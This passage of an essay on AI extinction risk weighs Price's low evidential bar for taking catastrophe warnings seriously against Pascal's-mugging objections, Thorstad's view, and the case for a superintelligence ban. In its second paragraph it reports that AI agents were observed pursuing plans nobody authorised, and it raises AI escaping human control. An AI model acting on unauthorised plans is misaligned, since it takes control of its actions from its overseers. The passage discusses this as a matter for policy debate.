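Critics can reply that any imaginable catastrophe would meet such a low bar. Price recognises this as a version of Pascal's mugging, and answers that we have to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm. He adds that the probabilities people give for AI are far from tiny. But if those probabilities are guesses, dividing them by 1,000 doesn't provide evidence for them. Price's answer also won't satisfy Bareis and colleagues, who think people come to look like experts partly by giving probabilities.

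The evidence from 2026 helps Price's case because it doesn't depend on anyone's guess about extinction. Researchers have now observed AI speeding up AI research and agents pursuing a plan that nobody authorised. These observations don't establish that AI will escape human control, but they do distinguish the danger from a purely imagined one, such as an alien invasion, for which nobody has comparable evidence.

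A more serious problem for Price is that the low bar also applies to arguments against a ban. Somebody could argue that banning superintelligence would doom humanity, because only a superintelligence could stop some future plague. If a small chance of extinction is enough to deserve attention, this possibility deserves it too. A government can use Price's rule to decide which dangers to investigate, but not to decide whether a ban would be safer than continuing development.

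Thorstad and Price disagree less than they seem to, because Thorstad asks what it takes to believe a prediction and Price asks what it takes to dismiss one. A government could doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming and still pay people to watch for it. The evidence it needs should also depend on what it plans to do. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would do a lot of harm if the fear turned out to be mistaken, so it needs a strong case. A much weaker case would justify making Anthropic show regulators the evidence it removed from METR's report.
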